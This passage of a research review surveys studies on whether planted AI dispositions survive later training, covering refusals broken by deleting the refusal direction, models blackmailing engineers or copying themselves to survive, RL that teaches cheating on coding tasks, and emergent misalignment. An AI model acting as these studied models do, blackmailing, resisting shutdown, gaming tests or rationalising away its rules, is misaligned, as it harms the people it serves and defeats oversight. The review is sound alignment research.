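
Minder and colleagues ran a similar test without that advantage, training their finished models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. Every model became worse at following the constitution and made riskier choices in the dilemmas, but the models with early reflections still did better than the others. The training also did some general damage, leaving the models unable to answer with a single letter, so Minder and colleagues had to score them in another way.

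Refusals were much more fragile. About 2% of direct harmful requests from a standard benchmark succeeded before the chemistry training, and 20% to 60% succeeded afterward, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data kept the figure near 2% and prevented most of the other losses, much as mixing in old questions did for Zheng and colleagues' biographies.

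Minder and colleagues found the same contrast when they disturbed the models without training them. In one test they changed the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in another they deleted the internal direction that represents refusal. Refusals broke down in all models in both tests. Choices in the dilemmas hardly changed with the new marker, and the early models still made the safest choices without the refusal direction. The ability to refuse a harmful request evidently depends on something narrower and easier to lose than the preferences models show in dilemmas.

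de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, compared a disposition that came from SFT alone with one that had synthetic documents behind it. They started from two released versions of Qwen3-32B that had both learned to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, which is supposed to make a model less attached to its own survival. One version had learned this only from SFT on responses written by Claude. The other had first gone through midtraining on documents about the philosophy. The test placed each model in simulated situations where a self-interested agent might let a person die or copy itself to another machine.

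de la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on generic instructions with answers in the model's own style of reasoning. Nothing in this data concerned survival or impermanence. Misconduct rose back toward the level of the original Qwen model in both. At its worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88% of the improvement, and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. Scores on a difficult science test recovered at the same time, so the model was becoming more capable as the disposition wore off.

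Midtraining evidently helped, though there was only one run per version, and the midtrained model had also seen more about the philosophy. The reason for the erosion is less obvious. In related experiments, Qwen3-32B itself wrote the generic answers. If it did so here, the later training was only partly unrelated, because the answers were samples from the original model and could pull the whole character, along with the style, back toward that model's. Another result fits this explanation. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed such answers into the SFT from the start, the model kept both its science score and its good conduct, but when they added them afterward, the conduct eroded.

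### Reasoning training, and tests further from the documents

None of these models went through the long reinforcement learning that produces current reasoning models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test that included it. The researchers trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same amount of misaligned documents and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not strengthen or hide the documents' effect.

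On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the model trained on aligned documents doing best and the one trained on misaligned documents doing worst. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. All three also chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had.

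The order disappeared in more realistic tests. Seven sets of chat evaluations included a check for deception built from real ChatGPT conversations, a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and questions that call for concern about people's long-term welfare. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on long-term welfare. In agentic tests, where models could break rules covertly or cheat on impossible programming tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

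These results could mean that the disposition faded during reasoning training, or that it never extended to chat and agentic work. OpenAI's researchers describe them both ways, writing that the harmful effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear with reasoning training and that alignment midtraining doesn't generalize to the realistic tests.

The chat results favor the second explanation for most of the gap. The model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents both scored at least as well as the untreated model on every chat test, and clearly better on two. If the documents had planted good conduct in one and bad conduct in the other, and both had then faded, their scores should have approached the untreated model's from above and below. The conduct that the documents depicted made little difference, but training on documents about AI alignment at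 all seems to have helped. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents made alignment more salient, so the model learned good conduct more readily during RL.

The disposition clearly took hold on the multiple-choice scenarios, and it showed little sign of fading there. As RL went on, scores stayed level or fell slightly in both the untreated model and the one trained on aligned documents. The gap between the two was smaller than in the original study, but that could be because these models were larger and reasoned before answering, rather than because the disposition faded.

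Cameron Tice read the outcome more favorably, though he accepted much of this. He stressed that the differences on multiple-choice questions had persisted through heavy RL and that the extra documents had also helped in chat, especially early in RL. Since scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during RL, the untreated model may have caught up later without the others getting worse. Tice also noted gains on a few agentic tests closer to the documents' topics. But he agreed that most of the benefit in chat probably came from salience rather than from the model taking on a character with good traits. He added that the team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that he expected better documents to have a larger effect.

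A test can measure whether a disposition survived later training only if the model showed the disposition on that test before the training began. If a model expressed a disposition on a questionnaire but never in its actions as an agent, the disposition's absence from those actions after later training is not forgetting. Likewise, a model that can recite a fact but could never use it to answer a new question has not forgotten the fact.

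### When the reinforcement learning rewards good conduct

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied situations in which an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. They trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, then on a generic set of conversations. The stories were not about blackmail or anything like it. Training on a large set of such documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

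The effect therefore extended to agentic behavior before RL began, whereas the effect of OpenAI's documents apparently had not. Kutasov and colleagues then ran RL on models with different starting data and found that the improvements did not shrink and that alignment kept rising, including in the baseline model without the extra data.

However, this RL used tasks that target harmlessness, so it rewarded the same general kind of conduct that the documents describe. The result shows that a good start remains an advantage when later training rewards similar behavior, but not what would happen under long training on mathematics and code with no reward for harmlessness. In a report on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic states that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks. OpenAI ran that kind of RL but began with a disposition that barely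 showed up in the tests of interest. Neither company's experiments began with a disposition that already governed an agent's actions and then applied long RL for capability alone, which would settle the question.

Kutasov and colleagues also give an example of an unwanted tendency that outlasted post-training. They concluded that the blackmail in Claude 4 came mostly from pretraining rather than from faulty rewards. Nearly all the harmlessness training at the time was chat without tools. They think that in an agentic scenario the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from earlier text, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, as one would expect if the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. Changing the training documents while keeping the later fine-tuning the same reduced the misconduct.

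On this account, the old tendency survived because post-training never covered the situations where it appears. An obscure fact survives for the same reason. This account also explains why a disposition can seem both durable and fragile in the same model, since post-training may replace it in conversation but leave it unchanged in agentic work.

### Compassion for animals

The steepest losses come from two small studies of concern for animals, a value that ordinary post-training neither rewards nor penalizes. The earlier study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with care for sentient beings. It tested the model with questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management, where a good answer considers the animals' interests without refusing to help.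 A second AI model graded the answers.

The model scored 76.8% after training on the documents and 47.9% after 2,500 ordinary instruction examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared it with a model that had learned the same value from questions and answers, whose score went from 40.4% to 41.7%. After 5,000 instruction examples, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%, so training on the documents no longer gave an advantage.

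Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, the document model improved slightly, but its advantage disappeared because the other model improved more. The other model had also learned to care about animals, so it isn't an untreated control. For these reasons, the final result doesn't show complete forgetting. In a separate comparison, a control trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, against 55.7% for a model trained on animal documents. A score near 50% may therefore be only slightly above what a model can reach without any animal documents.

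The animal documents also had a broader effect. Although they never mentioned human welfare, they made the model more compassionate toward people than the urban-density control did, and this difference was still significant after instruction tuning.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their losses conflict with Tice and colleagues' results and suggest that the order of training may be responsible, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant. The amount of text may also matter, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest amount that Tice and colleagues used. Baines and colleagues midtrained base models on far more text to plant a preference for the Charter, and the preference was still present when they first tested it, after a stage of general instruction tuning.

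Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a Llama model trained on 3,000 compassion documents and fine-tuned one copy on everyday helpfulness examples and another on coding problems. They trained two more copies with RL, using 1,500 prompts each. The table shows scores on the same 30 English questions.

| Later training | Helpfulness | Coding |
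|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| SFT, 5,000 examples | 35.7% | 65.2% |
| RL, 1,500 prompts | 15.4% | 30.3% |

An earlier version of the paper gave the RL scores as 18.7% and 32.0%, which were averages over slightly different sets of questions.

The gap between helpfulness and coding can't come from the number of examples, which was the same in each pair, or from the SFT settings, which the two runs shared. The coding copy did not differ significantly from the model before SFT. The loss extended to other languages even though all the fine-tuning was in English. On non-English questions, the helpfulness copy fell from 38.6% to 22.9%, while the coding copy rose to 48.6%.

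Poor data quality is a more serious alternative explanation. The helpfulness examples came from Dolly, which has known errors and many poor answers. On control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend concern to things that obviously can't feel, the helpfulness copy's score fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding copy's rose to 78%. About a tenth of a small sample of the helpfulness copy's answers were partly garbled. The helpfulness copy had become a worse model in general, which may explain some of its loss of compassion.

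A second test, of general moral reasoning, doesn't help separate these explanations. In one run on 67 English scenarios, the coding copy led by 25.5 points. In a multilingual run that also contained 67 English scenarios, it led on those by 2.8 points, which was not significant. This discrepancy suggests that the test, or the AI model that graded it, is too unstable to provide strong evidence.

The two copies in the RL comparison also learned from different reward models, so the subject of the training may not explain the difference between them. Both lost a great deal of compassion, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh found in the earlier study that RL for general helpfulness did not reduce compassion, though SFT did. Both teams used the same reward model for helpfulness, so something else in the training must explain the disagreement.

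Seawell and colleagues had no control model that went through the same fine-tuning without the animal documents, so their figures can't show what share of the gain was retained. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that an untreated base model scores 10.2% on an earlier version of the test and 17% to 20% after generic SFT. If those scores carried over to the later version, the helpfulness copy would have kept about a third of its gain. If the control instead scored 44.8%, like the urban-density model, the helpfulness copy would have kept none of it.

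Even with these gaps, the difference after SFT is large. Seawell and colleagues plausibly argue that it arises because helpfulness training uses the same internal representations as the planted value, while coding mostly uses others. One of their test questions comes from a rancher considering a cull of wild horses. The helpfulness copy answered with the most efficient methods and a budget. The coding copy also listed culling, but it discussed humane alternatives and the ethical difficulties. For this disposition, ordinary helpfulness data is mild contrary training, because a dataset like Dolly contains thousands of short answers to practical questions, few of which raise an ethical concern that the user did not mention. A model that learns to answer this way will stop raising such concerns about animals too, even though the dataset contains no claim that animals don't matter.

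## Planted dispositions followed by contrary training

The helpfulness examples gradually weakened a planted concern for animals as an unintended side effect. Baines and colleagues tested later examples that directly favor the opposite of a planted disposition, using the invented shipping world that earlier sections used to illustrate overwriting.

### A clerk with two possible motives

In this world, an AI clerk receives a list of trade runs and a list of crews that have bid for them, with each crew's skill, specialties, work record and fees. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least matches the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties. The Charter never mentions money. A profit-seeking clerk ignores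 these rules and picks the crew with the lowest total quote, because the payment for the run is fixed.

The Charter and the profit rule use different information, so a script can make them agree or disagree just by changing the prices. In one neutral example, a night worker at a harbor office asks who should take a run of difficulty 4. A crew called Kest has skill 5 and the other four have 3 or less, so only Kest qualifies. Kest is also the cheapest, with fees of 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest crew. Kest is therefore the right answer under both the Charter and the profit rule, and the training response names Kest without giving a reason.

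Training had three stages. In midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air trained four times on 47.5 million tokens of synthetic documents (the 190 million tokens mentioned earlier), mixed with an equal amount of general text. The documents, such as memos, audit reports and blog posts, were about AI clerks who follow the Charter or, for a second model, AI clerks who maximize profit. A control model trained on the same total amount of text, all of it general. Next, all three models trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction tuning data, which turned them into basic assistants. Finally, they trained twice on the 8,192 crew assignments, which taught them how to do the task.

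Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the two motives would lead to different crews. On average, the Charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest.

### What 164 examples changed

Some copies of each model saw only neutral assignments in the last stage, while others also saw 164 that favored one motive. The table repeats the rates given earlier and adds how often the model chose the rival crew. Each pair of figures shows how often the model chose the Charter's crew, then how often it chose the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

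| Model | Contrary examples favor | All examples neutral | 164 contrary examples | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Profit | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 81-fold |
| Control | Profit | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 12-fold |
| Profit | Charter | 5% / 92% | 38% / 46% | 15-fold |
| Control | Charter | 37% / 55% | 77% / 9% | 13-fold |

The paper describes both planted preferences as reversed, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the Charter's.

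The Charter model was trained on about 190,000 presentations of documents about the Charter and only 328 presentations of contrary examples. When the last stage included the contrary examples, the model chose the Charter's crew 13% of the time after 190 million tokens of Charter midtraining and only 17% of the time after 1 billion. This fits the earlier inference from the persona account that more text about a character need not make the character harder to change.

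If contrary examples act purely as evidence, as that account holds, they should multiply the odds between the two motives by the same factor in every model, whatever the starting odds. In the last column, the profit model fits this prediction well, because its odds changed by about as much as the control's. The Charter model does not fit, because a 12-fold change would have left it choosing the two crews about equally often, but it ended up choosing the cheapest six times as often as the Charter's. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, both planted motives weakened far more than predicted. The odds changed about 70-fold in the Charter version and 32-fold in the profit version, compared with about 8-fold in the control.

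In ordinary training, by contrast, the more wrong a model is on an example, the more that example changes its weights, and an example it already gets right barely changes them. A model with a strong preference for the Charter therefore receives larger corrections from the same 164 examples, so models that start far apart can end up close together. It is unclear why this didn't happen with the large profit model, and with only one training run, it may be chance.

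### Forgetting, or a new conclusion about the task?

The 90% and 13% figures come from two copies of a model, not from one model at two times. Before the last stage, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew in 33% of the test cases and the cheapest crew in 14%. Many of its other answers were unreadable because it had not yet learned the task. After training on neutral assignments, one copy chose the Charter's crew in 90% of cases. The copy that received the contrary examples never developed this strong preference and chose the Charter's crew in 13%.

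Since the neutral assignments fitted both motives, the 164 contrary examples were also the only later evidence about which one to follow. A new employee with the same records might conclude that this office wants the cheapest crew, without having forgotten any rules. The control supports this reading, because the contrary examples moved it strongly toward profit too, although it had no planted motive to forget.

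In a variant that helps test this reading, Baines and colleagues made 80% of the assignments neutral, with 10% favoring the Charter and 10% favoring profit. If the models were only following the balance of later evidence, the planted motives should still have determined their behavior. Instead, this mixture removed most of the effect of midtraining. But the result doesn't rule out that the models drew a new conclusion about the task, since seeing clerks choose both ways may have taught them that clerks follow no single motive.

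In another experiment in the same paper, Baines and colleagues used later examples that mostly supported the planted disposition. They reproduced Li and colleagues' model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about the principles it should follow. The model then trains on about 10,000 answers that follow those principles. Baines and colleagues replaced some of these with answers that violate the principles, then measured how often the models misbehaved in simulated work as agents.

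| Violating answers | With midtraining | Without midtraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% | 38 points |
| 2% | 31% | 65% | 34 points |

These results are for Qwen2.5-32B. A 2% share of bad answers still did considerable damage, even though the other 98% contradicted them. But midtraining kept most of its advantage, whereas the Charter model's lead over its control shrank from 53 points to 8. The comparison somewhat favors midtraining, because the original model misbehaved 67% of the time, and the copy without midtraining had almost no room to get worse.

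At 20% bad answers, the midtrained model was also back at 67%. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, was less sensitive and returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the answers were bad. Li and colleagues had reported flatter curves for the same experiment, which made midtraining look more robust. However, their curve for Qwen2.5 began at about 50% misconduct with no bad answers, which left it little room to rise, and another of their figures gives 5% for the same condition.

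So the Charter model's collapse was partly a new conclusion about an open question, and it would probably have been smaller if the other examples had supported the Charter. But the contrary examples moved the Charter model much further than they moved the control, which shows that they also weakened the planted preference itself.

The Charter model's remaining lead over the control may reflect a small surviving trace of the disposition. After neutral training, the model followed the Charter at about the same rate whatever the extra cost, but after the contrary examples it did so far less often as the extra cost rose. A clerk that wanted only the cheapest crew would choose it however small the price difference. But the models had trouble judging small price differences, so even a pure profit-seeker might often pick the Charter's crew when the prices were close.

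### Knowing the Charter without following it

Baines and colleagues also compared the two copies of the Charter model in conversation. They wrote 14 quiz questions about each of seven Charter clauses and asked the models to explain how they would choose a crew. They checked whether Charter rules appeared in answers about other subjects, such as how to break a tie between two nurses. They also posed everyday conflicts between following a rule and making more profit. In one, a supplier should get the next order under a fairness policy, but another is cheaper.

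The two copies gave nearly the same answers on all these tests, so a developer who tested only in conversation would have missed the change.

Knowledge that survives in this way may have little practical use. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Baines and colleagues added reminders to the prompt at test time. Telling the Charter model to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the Charter by name, made no significant difference. Only giving it the full list of rules did. If the planted disposition had needed only a cue, naming the Charter should have helped.

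This is the clearest case of a single model remembering the Charter for longer than it obeyed it, but a fair comparison would also need a test with 164 examples that misstate a clause of the Charter.

### Weakening without contrary examples

Some later training weakened the planted habits even though nothing in it opposed them. Baines and colleagues replaced the last stage with RL on neutral assignments. They needed a model that could already reason, so they midtrained a base version of Gemma 4 and added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version. After SFT on neutral assignments, this Charter model chose the Charter's crew more often than its control did, by 20 points in the full results and 34 in the main text. After RL without written reasoning, its lead was only 8 points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

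A plausible explanation is that RL strengthens whatever already earns reward. Before any assignment training, this Charter model chose the cheapest crew in 32% of the test cases and the Charter's crew in 26%. Both habits earn the same reward on neutral assignments, so the reward did not favor the Charter's crew, and RL could amplify the model's slight initial preference for the cheapest one.

When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, the Charter model began with a moderate lead, which shrank slightly over 256 steps of RL. In its reasoning, the model often used the Charter's rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to recall some of the rules or had ignored them.

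Python 4 is an invented programming language with odd conventions, such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. The midtraining documents described eight of its rules, and the later coding examples demonstrated only four. On problems that called for the other four, GLM-4.5-Air used the right rule 75% of the time before the coding examples, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 48% to 25% and then to 9%. None of the example solutions used these four rules, and the models may have learned from their absence, even though the examples did not contradict them. Short practical answers weakened concern for animals in a similar way.

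### When reinforcement learning rewards breaking the rules

The shipping experiment used a small amount of SFT to counter a single narrow motive. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) planted a fuller character and trained against it more forcefully. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favor America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so both are good markers of what the training added. The character training used synthetic documents, then SFT, then RL that rewarded following the constitution. By the end, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

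Khursheed and colleagues then ran further RL that rewarded breaking one of the rules. In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. In the other, it worked on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating.

The character training slowed the models' learning to answer disguised harmful requests but did not prevent it. Halfway through the RL, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same amount of RL. By the end, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward following the constitution on other prompts kept the rate down to 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule about harm learned just as slowly as the others, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on coding tasks,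 and adding RL that rewarded following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the character-trained models find reasons not to apply their rules rather than forget them. The models reasoned before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules did not cover the request, usually by reading the rule about harm very narrowly. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. Yet putting the constitution back in the prompt, or starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it, left the rate of harmful answers far from its earlier level. As with the Charter, knowledge of the rule clearly remained, but a tendency to obey it may not have.

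Other parts of the character held up better. After RL on the coding tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with gameable scoring. After the RL on harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, but the character-trained models lied hardly any more than before. However, all the models took more harmful actions in simulated work as agents, so the damage extended beyond the disguised requests.

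Of the two marker preferences, the taste in cheese mostly survived both kinds of RL, while the preference for America often eroded, even under RL that did not oppose the constitution. This is weak evidence against the idea that broader dispositions survive later training better, since loyalty to a country is a much broader attitude than a list of favored cheeses, which is almost a fact to memorize. The comparison covers only two preferences and one base model.

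Giving reasons for the rules did not protect them either. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons, another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from American interests. Models trained on the three versions were about equally easy to corrupt, although each version went through character training only once.

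This RL was deliberately artificial. Half of the prompts in the first version included the disguise, and every coding task in the second allowed cheating. Real training would probably reward bad conduct less consistently. The experiment also used only one modestly sized model and trained it only with low-rank adapters.

### Planting good conduct with reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used RL to plant a disposition that later training would try to remove. They defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model generated conversations that test these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, with grading criteria for each. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software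 of 620 working warehouse robots so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer suggests a safer way to get the effect.

These conversations replaced 5% of the company's usual RL data. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the resulting model with a baseline trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of compute. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, cheating and medical advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The gain depended on the reward, since they found no significant improvement on a representative set of ten evaluations when they used the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness.

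The trait-trained model was also less affected by instructions to behave badly. A prompt to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to prompts.

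To test resistance to further training, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on inaccurate and unsafe medical answers. One had gone through the trait RL, and the other had received no RL. The table shows how far each model's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | No RL | Trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
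| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait RL gave only slight protection on the health evaluations, which measure the behavior that the fine-tuning targeted, but it helped much more on the other three. The model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as it would have without trait RL, but the rest of its behavior worsened less.

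The comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because the other model had no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that long RL may make a model's existing behavior harder to change, regardless of what the RL rewards. Fine-tuning the baseline trained with the usual RL would have distinguished between the two explanations, but they report no such test.

Before the harmful fine-tuning, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Refusals don't explain all of its improvement, because it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that both models answered.

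### Bad advice that spreads

The broad fall in the model without RL is an example of emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned from narrow fine-tuning spreads to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025.

Contrary training can also undo a planted disposition quickly. Wang and colleagues needed only 140 good examples to bring GPT-4o almost completely back to normal answers. However, the differences in style that Rao and colleagues found may make such recoveries look faster than they are.

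If early documents about well-behaved AI made good character more robust, they should reduce emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their pretraining study, using their four main post-trained models. These were the control, one trained on data that left out most discussion of AI, and two trained with either aligned or misaligned documents throughout. They fine-tuned each on three sets of subtly harmful answers, which gave bad medical advice, encouraged risky investments or recommended dangerous sports.

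They then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled answers.

All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of the three datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the model trained on aligned documents recommended absolute censorship to its imagined ruler. Misaligned choices also rose substantially on the scenarios Tice and colleagues had written, where the aligned documents had made a large difference. Much of the documents' effect had survived ordinary post-training, so surviving ordinary training is poor evidence that a disposition will survive contrary training.

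Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast with the trait RL results. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for its own conduct, while Tice and colleagues mostly used documents that describe the conduct of other AI systems. The models also differed in size and in how much RL they had received, and the studies used different kinds of baseline. No experiment has compared the two methods by applying each to a copy of the same model and then fine-tuning both copies on the same harmful data.

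Midtraining documents can reduce emergent misalignment if they are designed to keep later unsafe examples from shaping a model's general behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one model prepared this way and then fine-tuned on risky advice gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on questions of the same kind and 17% on others, compared with 49% and 41% for a model without the preparation. Some prepared models benefited even though their midtraining documents were about misuse or rogue AI rather than risky advice.

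Inoculation prompting, in which the prompts include a request for the bad behavior, worked better than the method on questions like those in the fine-tuning data and about equally well on others. Both results fit the persona account, in which the meaning of a training example matters more than its wording.

### Does breadth make a disposition easier to move?

A broad disposition connects many kinds of conduct, so training on one of them may change the others. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example, but good conduct can spread this way too. When Jagadeesh and colleagues limited their 5% of special data to health conversations, the model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating, compared with the baseline's 0.14, although none of the special data involved code.

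These connections are fairly loose. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the scores of OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on many alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. A model can therefore become less honest in one setting and stay about as honest in another.

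In these studies, contrary training changed behavior outside the trained task to different degrees. The clerk that abandoned the Charter still favored rules over profit in conversation, and the character-trained models that learned to cheat at coding cheated less than the original model on writing tasks. But when Tice and colleagues trained models to give bad advice about money or sport, the models began to behave badly in general.

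Contrary training changed the behavior it targeted in all of these experiments, and the breadth of the disposition had no obvious influence on that. A choice between two crews, which is about as narrow as a disposition can be, changed after training on 164 examples. Breadth seems to affect what else changes. More kinds of later data can repair a broad disposition than a narrow one, and more kinds can damage it, including data that nobody meant to affect the model's character.

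It is harder to say whether bad conduct is easier to instill than good conduct. GPT-4o recovered after few examples, but it was returning to behavior that its original training had established, which may be much easier than improving on that behavior. The control clerks are a fairer comparison because they started without a planted motive and received the same number of examples in either direction. In the largest control, 164 examples shifted the odds 12-fold toward profit or 13-fold toward the Charter, depending on the direction of training. Some of the smaller controls shifted further toward profit, and others further toward the Charter.

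## What production models show from stage to stage

Developers train production models on far more data than these experiments use, and nobody plants a disposition in them to track through training. Researchers can still test a production model before and after a stage of training to see what has changed.

### Counting the questions that change

Harmon and colleagues did this for facts, with nearly 30 pairs of models. Each pair consists of a starting checkpoint and the same model after further training. They gave both models the same questions, covering almost 100 subjects. From the share that went from right to wrong, they subtract the flips expected from lucky guesses:

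$$F_{\text{true}}=F-\frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

Here $F$ is the raw share, $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is the number of options. A negative result counts as zero. The same amount is subtracted from the share of questions that went from wrong to right.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, because 15% of the questions went from right to wrong and 5% went the other way. Chance explains 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 3, or 2%, so true forgetting is 13% and the true gain is 3%. By the correction for guessing given earlier, the model really knew 73% of the answers at the start, so it has lost about 18% of what it knew. The average shows only a fall of 10 points. (The paper's own example has the same fall with 10% raw forgetting and puts the corrected figure at about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

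The correction works less well when a model can rule out some of the options. A model that guesses between two options and picks the right one half the time would show 25% raw forgetting if it took the same test twice with no training in between. The correction removes only 8 of those 25 percentage points. Harmon and colleagues sample answers with some randomness, so part of the forgetting they report may come from this kind of guessing. Averaging over several runs, as they do, makes the figure steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

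### Which knowledge goes, and when

The table summarizes their results. "Low" means less than 10% of the questions were forgotten, "moderate" means 10% to 20%, and "high" means more than 20%.

| Later training | Examples | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate, in all subjects | Small |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, worst for culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
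| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Small, except in open-ended mathematics |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Low to high | Mixed |

Larger models usually forgot less. Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT and RL together in the reasoning rows because the two had similar effects. Averaging a model's weights from before and after a stage did not reliably restore forgotten facts.

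Decay would explain the losses in culture and general knowledge, since training on mathematics and code rarely draws on such facts. But some of what the tests count as lost facts is a lost disposition to answer in the requested form. OpenCodeReasoner models, trained narrowly on code, forgot a lot by this measure, but when the options were numbers, they often answered with the number instead of the requested letter. Other code models put their answers inside Python code. When Harmon and colleagues tested coding and mathematics models with a plain chat prompt, forgetting appeared severe, but it shrank considerably when the prompt included worked examples. They warn that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, which this report calls suppression.

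The low figure for s1.1 and LIMO also calls for caution, because it might not hold after further training. Sheikh imitated recipes of this kind, and the model Sheikh trained on repeated solutions looked fine too until it went through another stage of training.

### Why real pipelines forget less than experiments

Harmon and colleagues rate seven of the ten earlier studies they review as showing high forgetting, but found much less forgetting in real pipelines. Part of this difference comes from the labels. One of the seven studies reported a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. A loss of 10% of the questions would be on the border between low and moderate in the table above.

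The rest of the contrast probably has several causes. Continual-learning experiments typically train a model on one narrow task after another, while developers mix many kinds of data. OpenThinker's broad mixture did less damage than OpenCodeReasoner's narrow one, and Zheng and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting of their invented biographies by mixing in old questions. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a finished Gemini model on synthetic conversations alone was much more likely to make its behavior collapse in strange ways than mixing those conversations into the regular SFT data.

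The facts also differ in how often and how recently the model saw them. A benchmark question about a famous treaty tests a fact that the pretraining corpus states many times, and the fastest forgetting after most of those exposures was over long before post-training. O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact in 24 steps and moved straight on to the next.

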